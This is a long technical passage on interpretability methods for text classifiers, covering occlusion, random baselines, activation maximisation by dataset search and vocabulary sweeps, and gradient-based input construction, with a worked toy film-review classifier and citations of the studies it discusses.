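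The effect was large for film reviews classified by Llama, an open language model from Meta. Random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient methods about 20 and Value Zeroing, a relative of occlusion that sets a word's internal representation to zero, 8. Random scores beat all the established methods on the test's version of sufficiency, where higher is better. They reached 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.032 for Value Zeroing.

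To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target π. If one method gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, it keeps 60% of them on average. Another method might rank the words identically but give them 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, and so keep 39%. The second set of scores is the square of the first, so both methods get the same result after the correction. Random scores then came last on sufficiency for film reviews with both Llama and Mistral, another open model.

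The results were less encouraging when Huang and Chan removed high-scoring words from the short texts of SST-2. Random scores ranked first of nine methods for one model and second for the other. Value Zeroing did worse than random for both models, and so did ReAGent, which replaces words with another model's suggestions. In general, methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the words wrongly. They didn't test plain word occlusion, which removes only one word and so changes the input far less. Still, their result is a reason not to claim that a few highlighted words are enough to produce the prediction. Basu and Chakraborty's comparisons with random sets of words, described earlier, support the same caution.

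Shilpika and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compared their own method with occlusion, LIME, ReAGent and two gradient methods on six language models with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They used seven prompts that the models had to continue or answer. Their method scored better than the others or close to them in most cases.

This comparison provides little evidence about occlusion for explaining classifiers. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and the task was text generation. The four evaluation measures were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change the explanation predicts and the change that occurs. Like occlusion, all four alter the prompt and record the change in the output, so none provides an independent answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution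 for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes such evaluation as ill-posed for open-ended generation, because nobody has a definite record of which inputs the model used.

Shilpika and colleagues' own method averages over all possible substitutes for a token, so it has the same weakness as input marginalisation when words are predictable. In their experiments, most tokens with scores near zero were predictable from the rest of the prompt, so a score near zero is not evidence that the model ignored the token.

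### Words and sentences

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) examined whether an open language model can stand in for a closed one when people want an explanation. They applied occlusion to eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages. They deleted one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds, which correspond to z.

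They then compared the effects across pairs of models using r², the share of the variation in one model's effects explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. The median r² was 0.451 for sentences and 0.168 for words, corresponding to correlations of about 0.67 and 0.41. The sentence figures come from 27,516 deletions, and the word figures from a sample of 10,000 of the 476,154 possible deletions.

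Random variation in the models' outputs explains little of the disagreement over sentences. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated the measurements, r² was at least 0.913, compared with 0.175 when they shuffled the effects. The 0.175 is for sentences, so it does not imply that the agreement on words was no better than chance.

A further analysis of the open models suggests why results were less consistent for words than for sentences. A deletion changes the vector from which the model computes its answer, and the effect on the log-odds depends on the size and direction of that change. Median agreement between models was 0.843 on size and 0.201 on direction for sentences, compared with 0.538 and 0.019 for words. The models were therefore somewhat alike in which words changed the vector most, but hardly alike in how closely the change lined up with "yes" or "no". Most single words probably matter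 little to the answer, so small differences between models can outweigh their shared response.

Two models can reach the same answer from different words, and occlusion would be right to rank those words differently, so low agreement doesn't show that occlusion gave a wrong result for any model. High agreement doesn't prove the rankings correct either, since the open models' attention weights agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.904, but accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in deletion effects. The study is therefore mainly a warning against using one model's word ranking to explain another model.

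Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in a passage had the largest effect on GPT-4o. The predictions were much better when one sentence clearly supported the answer. In the third of prompts where a sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's top sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple rule based on word overlap. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when the two models would agree.

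Occluding a closed model directly is still better than using such a substitute, but some services do not return the probabilities needed for a full ranking. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families for this reason.

The evidence suggests that occlusion is most trustworthy when one word or passage has a much larger effect than the rest, and still does when a different replacement is used. There is little reason to trust the ranking of words with small effects, because the tests with known answers checked only the top word or a planted one. For long texts, removing one sentence at a time is a sensible way to start, provided that the evidence lies within sentences. For a grammatical decision such as verb agreement, removing a whole sentence would not show which word mattered.

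An analyst can combine sentence-level and word-level occlusion by removing each sentence in turn, then each word in the sentence with the largest effect. For a review of ten sentences with twelve words each, this takes 23 runs of the classifier instead of 121. The analyst must measure a sentence's effect by removing the whole sentence, because the separate effects of its words may not add up to the same amount. Sentences can also make each other redundant, so if none has a large effect, the analyst should also remove them in pairs.

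## Activation maximisation by searching documents and vocabulary

Occlusion can only measure the words in a given document, whereas activation maximisation can search any set of inputs. If a(x) is the value to be maximised, for input x, and X is the set of inputs that the search covers, the goal is to find

x* = argmax a(x), for x in X

"Argmax" means the input at which a is highest, not the highest value itself. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and only the input varies. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) states the objective in this form for a single neuron, but a can also be a class score. In practice, analysts read a few dozen of the highest-scoring inputs, because the top input may rank first by accident.

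The answer depends on the target and on X. For the example classifier, the winners are as follows, with the target's highest value in brackets:

| Target | Best single words | Best texts of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "positive" (z) | excellent, superb (2) | Texts with "good", "8/10" and "excellent" or "superb", but without "not" (6.5) |
| Score for "negative" (−z) | Every word except "excellent", "superb", "good" and "8/10" (1) | Texts with "not" and "good" but none of the other listed words (2) |
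| Hidden neuron for "not" with "good" | None (0 for every word) | Texts with both words (1) |

The search for the most negative single word produces a tie among almost the whole vocabulary, because no single word can push this classifier below its default. The search on the hidden neuron does find "not" with "good", but it doesn't show which class the neuron supports. That depends on the neuron's weight in the class score, which is −3 here.

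### Searching a dataset

Dataset search restricts X to existing documents:

1. Choose a class score or a hidden neuron as the target.
2. Run the classifier on every document and record the target's value. If the network computes a value for each token, keep the highest value and its position.
3. Sort the documents by this value.
4. Read the top ones and describe what they have in common.

Searching 25,000 reviews takes 25,000 runs of the model. Each run computes every neuron's activation and every class score, so one pass through the collection is enough for all of them. Reading the results takes longer, because twenty documents for each of the 768 neurons in one layer of BERT add up to 15,360 documents.

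The search returns documents, and the analyst still has to work out which of their words mattered. A review that scores 6.5 in the example contains "excellent" or "superb", "good", "8/10" and perhaps a hundred other words. Some of these, such as "masterpiece", may be common in top reviews only because they tend to accompany "excellent". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that, in general, top examples explain an activation only by correlation. Occlusion can then show which of the candidate words affect the score, unless some are redundant. Top reviews also can't reveal the effect of "not", because a review with "not" and "good" scores 3 points less and drops down the list.

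Convolutional networks make it easier to get from documents to words. Each filter slides along the text and scores every run of, for example, three words. Max-pooling then keeps only the filter's highest score, so each activation comes from one short phrase. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) collected these phrases from the training documents for each of a classifier's 30 filters and displayed them as a word cloud, with larger type for higher activations. Ten crowd workers judged which class each cloud suggested, and the researchers compared their answers with the class that the filter's output weights favoured. Where the two differed, the researchers could disable the filter by setting its output weights to zero and then retrain the output layer. They report that this improved classifiers trained on flawed datasets. The hidden neuron in the example still needs this check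 of its output weights.

Transformers mix information from the whole text into every token's vector, so a short phrase may not account for an activation. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) studied a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each token's 768-number vector from at most 8 of 6,144 features. Their tool shows the snippets that activate a feature most and the classes predicted for the articles they come from. One feature responds to match statistics and is active mainly in articles that the classifier correctly labels as sport. Five doctoral students tried the tool, and some found features whose behaviour they couldn't reproduce. Kerrigan and colleagues explain that pasting a snippet into the tool may give a different activation because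 words outside the snippet contributed to the original.

### Sweeping the vocabulary

A vocabulary sweep restricts X to single words. The analyst gives the classifier each word in turn, records the target's value and ranks the words. For BERT this takes 30,522 very short runs. Ordered pairs would take about 930 million runs, so sweeps rarely go beyond single words.

For the example classifier, "excellent" and "superb" score highest at 2, followed by "8/10" at 1.5 and "good" at 1. Every other word scores −1, the same as an empty text. The sweep finds the shortcut "8/10" without needing a review that contains it. It also gives "excellent" and "superb" full credit, whereas occlusion gives each of them zero in "excellent superb film". But the sweep misses "not", which can reverse the classifier's decision, because a one-word text can't contain both "not" and "good".

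A carrier sentence, a fixed text with a gap for the word, supplies the missing context. The table gives the score z for each word in three carriers:

| Word in the gap | Alone | "___ good film" | "not ___ film" | "excellent ___ film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| excellent | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| superb | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8/10 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| good | 1 | 1 | −2 | 4 |
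| not | −1 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| film | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With "___ good film", "not" drops to the bottom of the ranking, which reveals its role. But "good" now ties with "film", because the carrier already contains "good". After "not", "good" becomes the lowest-scoring word in the vocabulary, and in "excellent ___ film", "superb" looks irrelevant. Scores therefore depend on the carrier, just as occlusion results depend on context. Scores from different carriers are comparable only after subtracting each carrier's score with the gap left empty, since "film" scores 1 in the second column only because the carrier contains "good".

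Real carriers also add a grammatical bias. "The film was ___" suits adjectives, so a verb or a rating in the gap makes the sentence odd, and the score may reflect that. Repeating the search with several carriers and comparing the rankings reduces both problems, but ten carriers take ten times as many runs as one.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a language-model feature whose description mentioned wine and coffee. The word "coffee" alone didn't activate it, but "cup of poison" did, so testing single words would not have shown what the feature responds to. Another feature responded weakly to "coffee" alone and more strongly to other words near a mention of coffee. For example, "Africa" activated it in a text about coffee but not in one about zebras.

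### Sweeping one filter at a time

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, compared sweeps with dataset search inside convolutional sentiment classifiers. A filter that covers three words has three slots, each with its own weights. Its score for a phrase is the sum of three slot scores:

score = w_1 · f_1 + w_2 · f_2 + w_3 · f_3

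Here w_1 to w_3 are the embeddings of the three words, and f_1 to f_3 are the weights of the three slots. Because the slots' scores are added together, the best phrase consists of the best word for each slot. Finding it takes three passes through the vocabulary instead of a test of every three-word combination.

The best possible phrases were unlike anything people write. For one filter trained on electronics reviews, the highest-scoring phrase in real text was "poorly designed junk", at 7.31, while the three sweeps produced "poorly displaying landfill", at 10.28. Averaged over the filters, the best real phrase scored 30% less than the best possible one. Jacovi and colleagues also found that most of the top words in a slot never appeared in high-scoring real phrases. For example, "crt", an old type of screen, scored near the top of one filter's first slot. They explain that if "crt" rarely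 or never occurs there alongside other high-scoring words, max-pooling usually discards its phrases. Its score then has no effect on training and is essentially random. This is the out-of-distribution problem again, and sweeps are especially prone to it because they select the highest scores from thousands of words, including accidental ones.

The lowest-ranked words were informative too. In one filter, "is extremely useful" scored 9.5, but "not" in the second slot scored −3.4, which reduced "is not useful" to 2.86. The filter had learned to reject negated praise, and an analyst who read only the top words would miss this. Unlike the single-word sweep of the example classifier, a slot sweep can detect "not", because the filter scores it separately.

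Real phrases also explained activations that would look like mistakes in a word list. One filter for favourable reviews responded to "go wrong", which indicates praise in the Yelp data because it nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". Jacovi and colleagues recommend grouping a filter's high-scoring real phrases by their pattern of slot scores, since one filter often detects several unrelated kinds of phrase.

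### Adding up the filters' responses

Marzban and Crick (2021), in *Interpreting Convolutional Networks Trained on Textual Data*, wanted a single importance score for every word in the vocabulary. They describe their formula as an application of activation maximisation:

importance(w) = Σ_f Σ_s Σ_i w_i × F_fsi

Here w_i is the i-th number in the word's embedding, and F_fsi is the matching weight in slot s of filter f. The network's first layer had 32 filters with 5 slots each, and each embedding had 100 numbers. The formula adds up all 160 slots' responses to the word.

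This is a vocabulary sweep whose target is the total response of the first layer, rather than a class score or a single neuron's activation. It still fits the general definition. Suppose a first layer has three filters. One responds to "excellent" with 1, another to "dreadful" with 1 and the third to "film" with 5. If the later layers multiply these responses by 3, −3 and 0, "film" has no effect on the class score, but the formula ranks it first. "Excellent" and "dreadful" get the same importance although they push the score in opposite directions. Opposite responses also cancel, so a word that scores 4 in one filter and −4 in another gets zero, even if the network relies heavily on both responses.

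Marzban and Crick trained the network on 50,000 IMDB film reviews, using 90% for training and 10% for testing. They first removed punctuation, numbers and stop-words, which are very common words such as "the". Shortcuts such as "8/10" therefore can't appear in the ranking, and "not" probably can't either, since standard stop-word lists usually include it.

To test the ranking, they trained new networks on reviews that contained only some of the words. They kept the embeddings fixed in one series and trained them with the rest of the network in another.

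| Words in the reviews | Test accuracy, fixed embeddings | Test accuracy, learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| All 23,363 | 83.19% | 85.33% |
| Top 10% | 83.67% | |
| Top 5% (1,169 words) | 82.53% | 84.42% |
| Top 1% | 78.16% | |
| Random 5% | | 64.29% |
| All except the top 5% | | 74.52% |

The top 5% did almost as well as the full vocabulary and about 20 points better than a random 5%. The formula clearly favours words that help to predict the label. But part of the gap may come from word frequency. Most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a random 5% probably leaves many reviews nearly empty. A fairer comparison would use random words with the same frequencies as the top 5%.

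The results don't establish that the original network relied on those words. Each accuracy comes from a new network, trained from scratch on the words that remained. A high accuracy shows that those words in the reviews contain enough information about the label, but the original network could have relied on other words that contain the same information. The network trained without the top 5% still reached 74.52%, so the other words also contained plenty of information about the label.

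Another of Marzban and Crick's experiments suggests that the formula leaves out a lot. They shuffled the 160 slots across the filters, froze them and retrained the later layers, and test accuracy fell from 83.19% to 78.45%. If each slot moved as a whole, the sum over all slots stayed the same, so the formula would give every word the same importance in both networks. When they gave the first layer random weights instead, the later layers still reached 67.93%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. A ranking based on random weights would be arbitrary, even though that network had evidently learned to use some words.

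A direct test would be to keep the original network, delete the top-ranked words from its input and measure the change in the class score. Marzban and Crick mention an experiment of this kind as future work.

### Top examples that change with the corpus

Searching a dataset can't find kinds of input that the dataset lacks. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a neuron that predicts the word "race" in a network trained on picture captions. The highest-scoring five-word phrase in the captions was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. A gradient method that constructs new inputs found a phrase about both horses and motorcycles, with an activation of 13.32. A description of the neuron based only on the caption search would have been too narrow.

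Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) argue more generally, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that a neuron may appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex, because any common collection of texts covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They searched four corpora for the sentences that most activated a BERT neuron and found that different corpora could suggest different meanings for the same neuron.

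Their control experiment used random directions. A random direction is a mixture of all the neurons with random weights, so there is no reason to expect it to have a meaning. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for 25 neurons and in 82% of those for 33 random directions. They found one in only 14% of random sets of sentences, so they were not simply finding patterns everywhere. The original paper gives no confidence intervals, but the two high figures are close enough to show that a clear pattern among the top examples is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. One explanation Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that sentences with similar vectors tend to resemble each other, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will have something in common.

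This objection is weaker when the target is a class score, because the classifier uses class scores to choose the label, whereas a hidden neuron may respond to a clear pattern without influencing the label. For both targets, the results still depend on the corpus. If none of the reviews searched contain a rating, the top documents for "positive" won't show that the classifier uses "8/10" as a shortcut.

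The obvious remedy for the illusion is a more varied corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studies neurons that predict one particular next word and draws its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many text collections. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these collections. The paper also notes that the illusion could return if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text. Testing on a second corpus can reveal that a neuron's description is too narrow, but not whether the classifier uses the neuron.

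Reading examples below the top of the list also helps. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that when a feature responds to several things, its description depends largely on which of them dominates the top examples. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) also sampled texts at evenly spaced levels between zero and the highest activation. They warn that a feature could respond consistently to something and still have no function, so they also changed features' activations directly and observed the model's behaviour.

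Some disagreement between corpora is only noise. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied a common procedure in which one language model describes a feature from its top examples and another scores the description by using it to predict where the feature is active. They measured how stable each feature's score was, with 1 meaning perfectly stable. With the most stable of their four scoring methods, changing the corpus gave a stability of 0.15 for one model and 0.41 for the other. Drawing different examples from the same corpus gave 0.18 and 0.07, while rewording the description gave 0.82 and 0.93. These figures are for the scores; the descriptions themselves stayed similar. Still, an analyst who gets different results from two corpora should first compare two random halves of one corpus. If the halves disagree as much as the corpora do, sampling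 noise is enough to explain the difference.

### Reading weights as words

A more radical way to avoid corpus dependence is to use no corpus at all. A language model stores an output vector u_v for every word v in its vocabulary, which it uses to score that word as the next one. Multiplying a neuron's weights w by each of these vectors gives

score of word v = w · u_v

The highest-scoring words are a guess at what the neuron deals with. Finding them takes one matrix multiplication and no runs of the model. The slot scores in a convolutional classifier are similar, but they are exact because the first layer multiplies the word embeddings directly. Neurons in later layers receive vectors that earlier layers have transformed. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the method's main limitation as its assumption that these internal vectors share a space with the output vocabulary.

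Another difficulty is that some neurons respond to several things, so their word lists mix unrelated topics. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) try to separate these topics with a method called ROTATE. It looks for directions close to the neuron's weights on which a few words score extremely high or low and the rest score near zero. After finding one, it excludes those words and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector.

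They tested whether the resulting descriptions predict activations in two language models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Another model wrote 40 texts that matched a description and 40 that did not, and the description passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's descriptions passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33–49% for descriptions from sparse autoencoders and 17–25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top words from the neuron's unrotated weights, did no better than chance on Gemma, so a list of the words closest to a neuron's weights is weak evidence of what activates it.

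Avrahamy and colleagues also combined each neuron's ROTATE descriptions into one and compared it with descriptions based on top-activating texts. A language model judged which description better explained a given activation. On texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, ROTATE won 63–69% of comparisons with the strongest alternative. On the top 100 texts, it nearly tied with another alternative, which combined top texts with a word list from the weights. We would expect this if top examples describe a neuron's strongest activations well and the rest of its behaviour badly.

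ROTATE finds its directions without data, but the language model that described them also received top-activating texts from the Pile, a text corpus. Avrahamy and colleagues did not test the method on text classifiers. A classifier's last layer usually holds one weight vector per class instead of one per word, so an analyst would have to take word vectors from the embedding table or from the model before fine-tuning, and check that they still fit the layer being analysed.

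## Activation maximisation by constructing an input

Input optimisation constructs a new input, usually by following gradients. It can combine words that never occur together in a dataset, whereas dataset search can return only existing texts and a vocabulary sweep rarely tests more than single words. However, the constructed input may not be text.

### Why gradient ascent suits pixels better than words

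Gradient ascent improves an input in small steps. If a(x) is the class score or activation to maximise, each step replaces x with

x + η × ∇a(x)

The gradient ∇a(x) lists how fast a rises with each number in x, and η sets the size of the step.

Images suit this procedure because their brightness values can change by small amounts. Raising a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 gives another image, and a person can still look at the result after a thousand such steps. A text, however, consists of tokens from a fixed list. The network converts each token into an embedding, whose numbers can also change by small amounts, but only 30,522 points in BERT's 768-dimensional embedding space correspond to tokens, so a small step away from the embedding of "good" leads to a point that represents no word.

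Researchers have tried three main ways round this. The first is to let the embedding take any value during optimisation and look up the nearest word afterwards. The second is to optimise a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The third is to swap whole tokens, using the gradient only to choose promising swaps.

### Moving an embedding and taking the nearest word

The simplest method treats an embedding like an image:

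1. Put a random vector where a word's embedding would go.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the target with respect to that vector.
3. Move the vector a small step along the gradient, and repeat until the target stops rising.
4. List the vocabulary words whose embeddings are nearest to the final vector, usually by cosine.

Baeumel and colleagues used a variant of this method, called feature textualization, on 924 neurons spread over BERT's twelve layers. They adjusted a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each vocabulary entry, rather than the embedding itself. BERT's embedding table converts this list into a vector of 768 numbers. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron, found by trying the whole vocabulary, produced an average of only 1.28. The vectors also weren't close to any real word. Their average cosine similarity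 with the nearest word embedding was 0.124, whereas "sofa" has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude from these results that single neurons in BERT don't encode words. They also argue that describing a neuron by its best word is unfaithful, because that word produces so little of the neuron's possible activation. This second argument is weaker if the aim is to find the words a classifier relies on. In normal use, BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so a neuron's response to the points between them never affects a prediction. Baeumel and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of a network instead of revealing what it has learned.

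The method worked better on groups of neurons. Each group contained the neurons that one of 100 words activated most strongly, relative to each neuron's maximum, and a vector was then optimised for the group's average activation. With 250 neurons, the word nearest to the vector was the original one in 67% of cases. Other nearby words often made sense too, such as "crowds" and "audience" for "crowd". With ten neurons, the original word was never the nearest. Because the word determined which neurons went into the group, this tests whether the method can recover a word when there is one to recover. It doesn't show that an arbitrary group has a readable meaning. A class score also combines many neurons, so it might behave more like these groups. The experiments didn't test this, because they used BERT before any fine-tuning and there was no class score to maximise.

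### An optimised vector for film reviews

Lopes (2020), in *An Integrative Approach to Visualizing Recurrent Neural Networks*, adjusted an embedding directly to maximise the output of a text classifier. The classifier was a two-layer LSTM trained on 17,500 IMDB film reviews, and it labelled 84.6% of 25,000 test reviews correctly. The embedding was a single vector of 100 numbers, used in place of an entire review. Each number started at a random value within its range across the vocabulary, and the optimisation stopped once a step changed the output by less than 0.000001.

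The classifier rated the final vector 98% positive. Many of the ten nearest words by cosine similarity were film ratings, including bad ones such as "3/10". Lopes then ran all 25,000 words in the vocabulary through the classifier, and the highest-scoring words were also ratings. This result agrees with what Rajwadi and colleagues found by occlusion in another network trained on IMDB reviews.

The list of favourable evidence includes "3/10", a low rating. Lopes attributes this to the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The deeper cause is probably the embeddings. "3/10" and "8/10" occur in similar contexts, so training gives them similar embeddings even though they indicate opposite verdicts.

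A made-up classifier with two-number embeddings shows how the sign gets lost. The first number is high for ratings, the second is high for favourable words, and the score is z = 2 × the second number. Suppose ascent starts at (4, 0). The first number has no effect on the score, so it stays at 4, while the second rises to 2.

| Input | Embedding | Cosine with the optimised vector | z | Probability of "positive" |
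|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised vector | (4, 2) | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 8/10 | (3, 1) | 0.99 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3/10 | (3, −1) | 0.71 | −2 | 0.12 |
| excellent | (0, 2) | 0.45 | 4 | 0.98 |

"3/10" ranks above "excellent" by cosine, even though "3/10" lowers the score and "excellent" raises it as much as the optimised vector does. Straight-line distance gives the same order, since "3/10" is 3.2 away from the optimised vector and "excellent" is 4 away.

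The 98% in Lopes's experiment is likewise the score for the vector, not for any of its neighbours. An analyst therefore has to run each recovered word through the classifier and record its score, which takes ten more runs for a list of ten. Testing the words in ordinary reviews would also show whether they still matter when other words surround them.

Ascent took fewer than 1,000 steps on average, compared with 25,000 runs for the sweep. The difference in computing time is smaller, because each step also needs a backward pass and the steps must run in sequence, whereas a sweep can process many words at once. The sweep also gives every word's actual score, with the right sign. It is the better choice for single words and a classifier of this size. Ascent is more useful for longer inputs, because a vocabulary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² sequences of five words.

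Lopes also wanted to explain why the classifier had labelled a favourable review of *Toy Story 4* negative, with 84% confidence. LIME gave the most weight to "Toy", "Story", "4" and "numbers". The list of ratings didn't explain the label because it described the classifier's general behaviour, not its response to that review. Lopes suggests optimising a word while keeping the surrounding text fixed, which would make the result specific to that context.

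### Optimising a probability distribution over words

Looking up a word's embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a list that has a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word. Baeumel and colleagues and Poerner and colleagues both optimised this list instead of the embedding. Poerner and colleagues also tried ways of making the list converge to a single word.

If the entries can take any value, the optimiser may fill one position with an impossible mixture of words. In the example classifier, no single word activates the hidden neuron for "not" with "good", but entries of 5 for both "not" and "good" in the same position give it an activation of 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Applying softmax to the list prevents this by making the entries positive and making them add up to 1. The optimum may still be a blend, such as 60% of one word and 40% of another, which is unlike anything the network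 received in training.

The Gumbel softmax pushes the blend towards a single word. If p_v is the current probability of word v, the network receives the weights

q_v = exp((ln p_v + g_v) / τ) / Σ_u exp((ln p_u + g_u) / τ)

Here g_v is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. Because of the noise, each word v gets the largest weight with probability p_v. A low temperature gives the top word nearly all the weight. Without noise, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1, become 0.69 and 0.31 at τ = 0.5, and become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1.

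The full procedure has five steps:

1. Give every position in the text a random distribution over the vocabulary.
2. Draw the noise, compute the weights q and feed the network the weighted average of the word embeddings.
3. Adjust the distributions in the direction that raises the target.
4. Lower the temperature a little and repeat from step 2.
5. At the end, take the most probable word at each position.

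While the temperature is high, the gradient can shift weight gradually between words. Once the temperature is low, the network's input is close to real words, so little changes when the last step keeps only the word with the most weight.

Poerner and colleagues compared the methods on a network trained on 566,435 picture captions. One part of the network predicts the next word and another predicts features of the picture. Free embeddings, unrestricted lists and plain softmax were not competitive with searching the captions. The Gumbel softmax produced significantly higher activations than the search in all four comparisons, which covered output neurons and groups of hidden neurons in both parts of the network.

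The constructed phrases are readable as lists of words but not as sentences. For one neuron in the picture part, the best phrase in the captions was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", with an activation of 48.44, while the constructed phrase was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.46 (the misspelling comes from the network's vocabulary). The constructed phrases for this part rarely contained function words such as "a" and "and", so Poerner and colleagues infer that it ignores them. Searching the captions suggested the opposite, because people who write captions can't leave these words out. In the part that predicts the next word, the constructed phrases did contain some function words. For example, the phrase for a neuron that predicts "umbrella" ended in "under an".

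Poerner and colleagues assume that a higher activation means a better description of the neuron. The word "fangs" is a reason to doubt this, because it may contribute to the activation or may simply not have lowered it when the search ended. Occluding each word of the constructed phrase in turn would help to distinguish these possibilities.

The method has had less success with larger models. Alex Bäuerle and James Wexler tried it on BERT in the blog post *What does BERT dream of?* ("dreaming" is an informal name for constructing inputs this way). In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) describe that attempt as unsuccessful and cite the post for the finding that replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest token can lead to low activations.

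### Rewriting sentences to suit a classifier

In *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019) used the Gumbel softmax to train a second network that rewrites whole sentences. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that encodes a sentence and then reproduces it, until it copied 99% of tokens correctly. They then passed its output to a classifier with fixed weights and used the classifier's gradients to adjust the half of the autoencoder that writes the sentence. They always gave the classifier real words and used the Gumbel softmax's smooth output only to compute the gradients. After this training, the rewritten sentences should contain more of what the classifier responds to.

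This experiment used actual sentiment classifiers, and the rewrites varied with the classifier's design. One classifier averaged the embeddings of the words in a sentence. For a review that called a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it", the rewrite contained "hate" eight times in a row. Repetition makes sense for this classifier because each additional copy moves the average. With a convolutional classifier, the rewriting network mostly replaced unimportant words with prepositions and determiners and repeated little. Pfeiffer and colleagues explain that max-pooling keeps only the strongest response, so a second copy of a word adds nothing. With an LSTM, the rewriting network often inserted the unknown-word token, perhaps because the LSTM had learned to ignore it.

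None of these rewritten sentences reads well, but the repetition reveals something about how each classifier combines words. Readers who expect a natural paraphrase would miss this.

Pfeiffer and colleagues also trained the rewriting network to produce the opposite label, with a penalty for moving too far from the original sentence's average embedding. For the LSTM, this succeeded on 98% of test sentences in both directions. The most frequent words in the sentences rewritten as negative were "nothing", "awkward" and "lacking", which look like evidence against a film. The most frequent words in those rewritten as positive were "but", "come" and "it", which are harder to interpret. These words may reflect the rewriting network's tendencies as much as the classifier's, so they too need testing on the classifier directly.

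### Swapping tokens by estimated gain

The third approach keeps real tokens at every step and uses the gradient to estimate which swap would help. If the token u has embedding e_u and its possible replacement v has embedding e_v, then

estimated gain = (e_v − e_u) · ∇a

where ∇a is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, trace this estimate to Ebrahimi and colleagues (2018), who used it to construct misleading inputs for text classifiers. A common search procedure, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses it as follows:

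1. Start with a text of fixed length, such as 12 random tokens.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards once to estimate the gain from every possible swap. For 12 positions and BERT's vocabulary, there are about 366,000.
3. Choose a few dozen swaps at random from the most promising ones.
4. Run the network on each of the resulting texts and keep the best.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

The fourth step is necessary because the estimates can be wrong. In "excellent film", the example classifier's gradient is 3 for "excellent" and 0 for "superb", since "superb" adds nothing while "excellent" is there. The estimated effect of replacing "excellent" with "superb" is therefore a drop of 3, but the score stays at 2.

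Cardoso and colleagues measured how reliable the estimates are on features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Among the swaps they sampled, those that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the largest improvements tended to be near the top. Repeated searches from the same starting text also ended with different activations, and the median gap between the best and worst was 20% of the highest activation in a dataset. In a similar test, Thompson and colleagues ran 60 searches on one neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation in each search ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single search is therefore weak evidence that a neuron's activation or a class score can't go higher.

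Changing one token at a time can also leave a search stuck. Suppose the target is the example classifier's hidden neuron for "not" with "good", and the starting text is "film film". Replacing only one word leaves the activation at zero, so the search can't identify a useful first swap. Thompson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with words that consist of two tokens.

Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, reduces these problems by starting from texts built out of likely continuations and developing several groups of texts separately. It reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of 486 features. None of these features was the class score of a trained text classifier, but the method needs only a gradient, so it would also apply to a class score.

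### Unnatural text and fluency penalties

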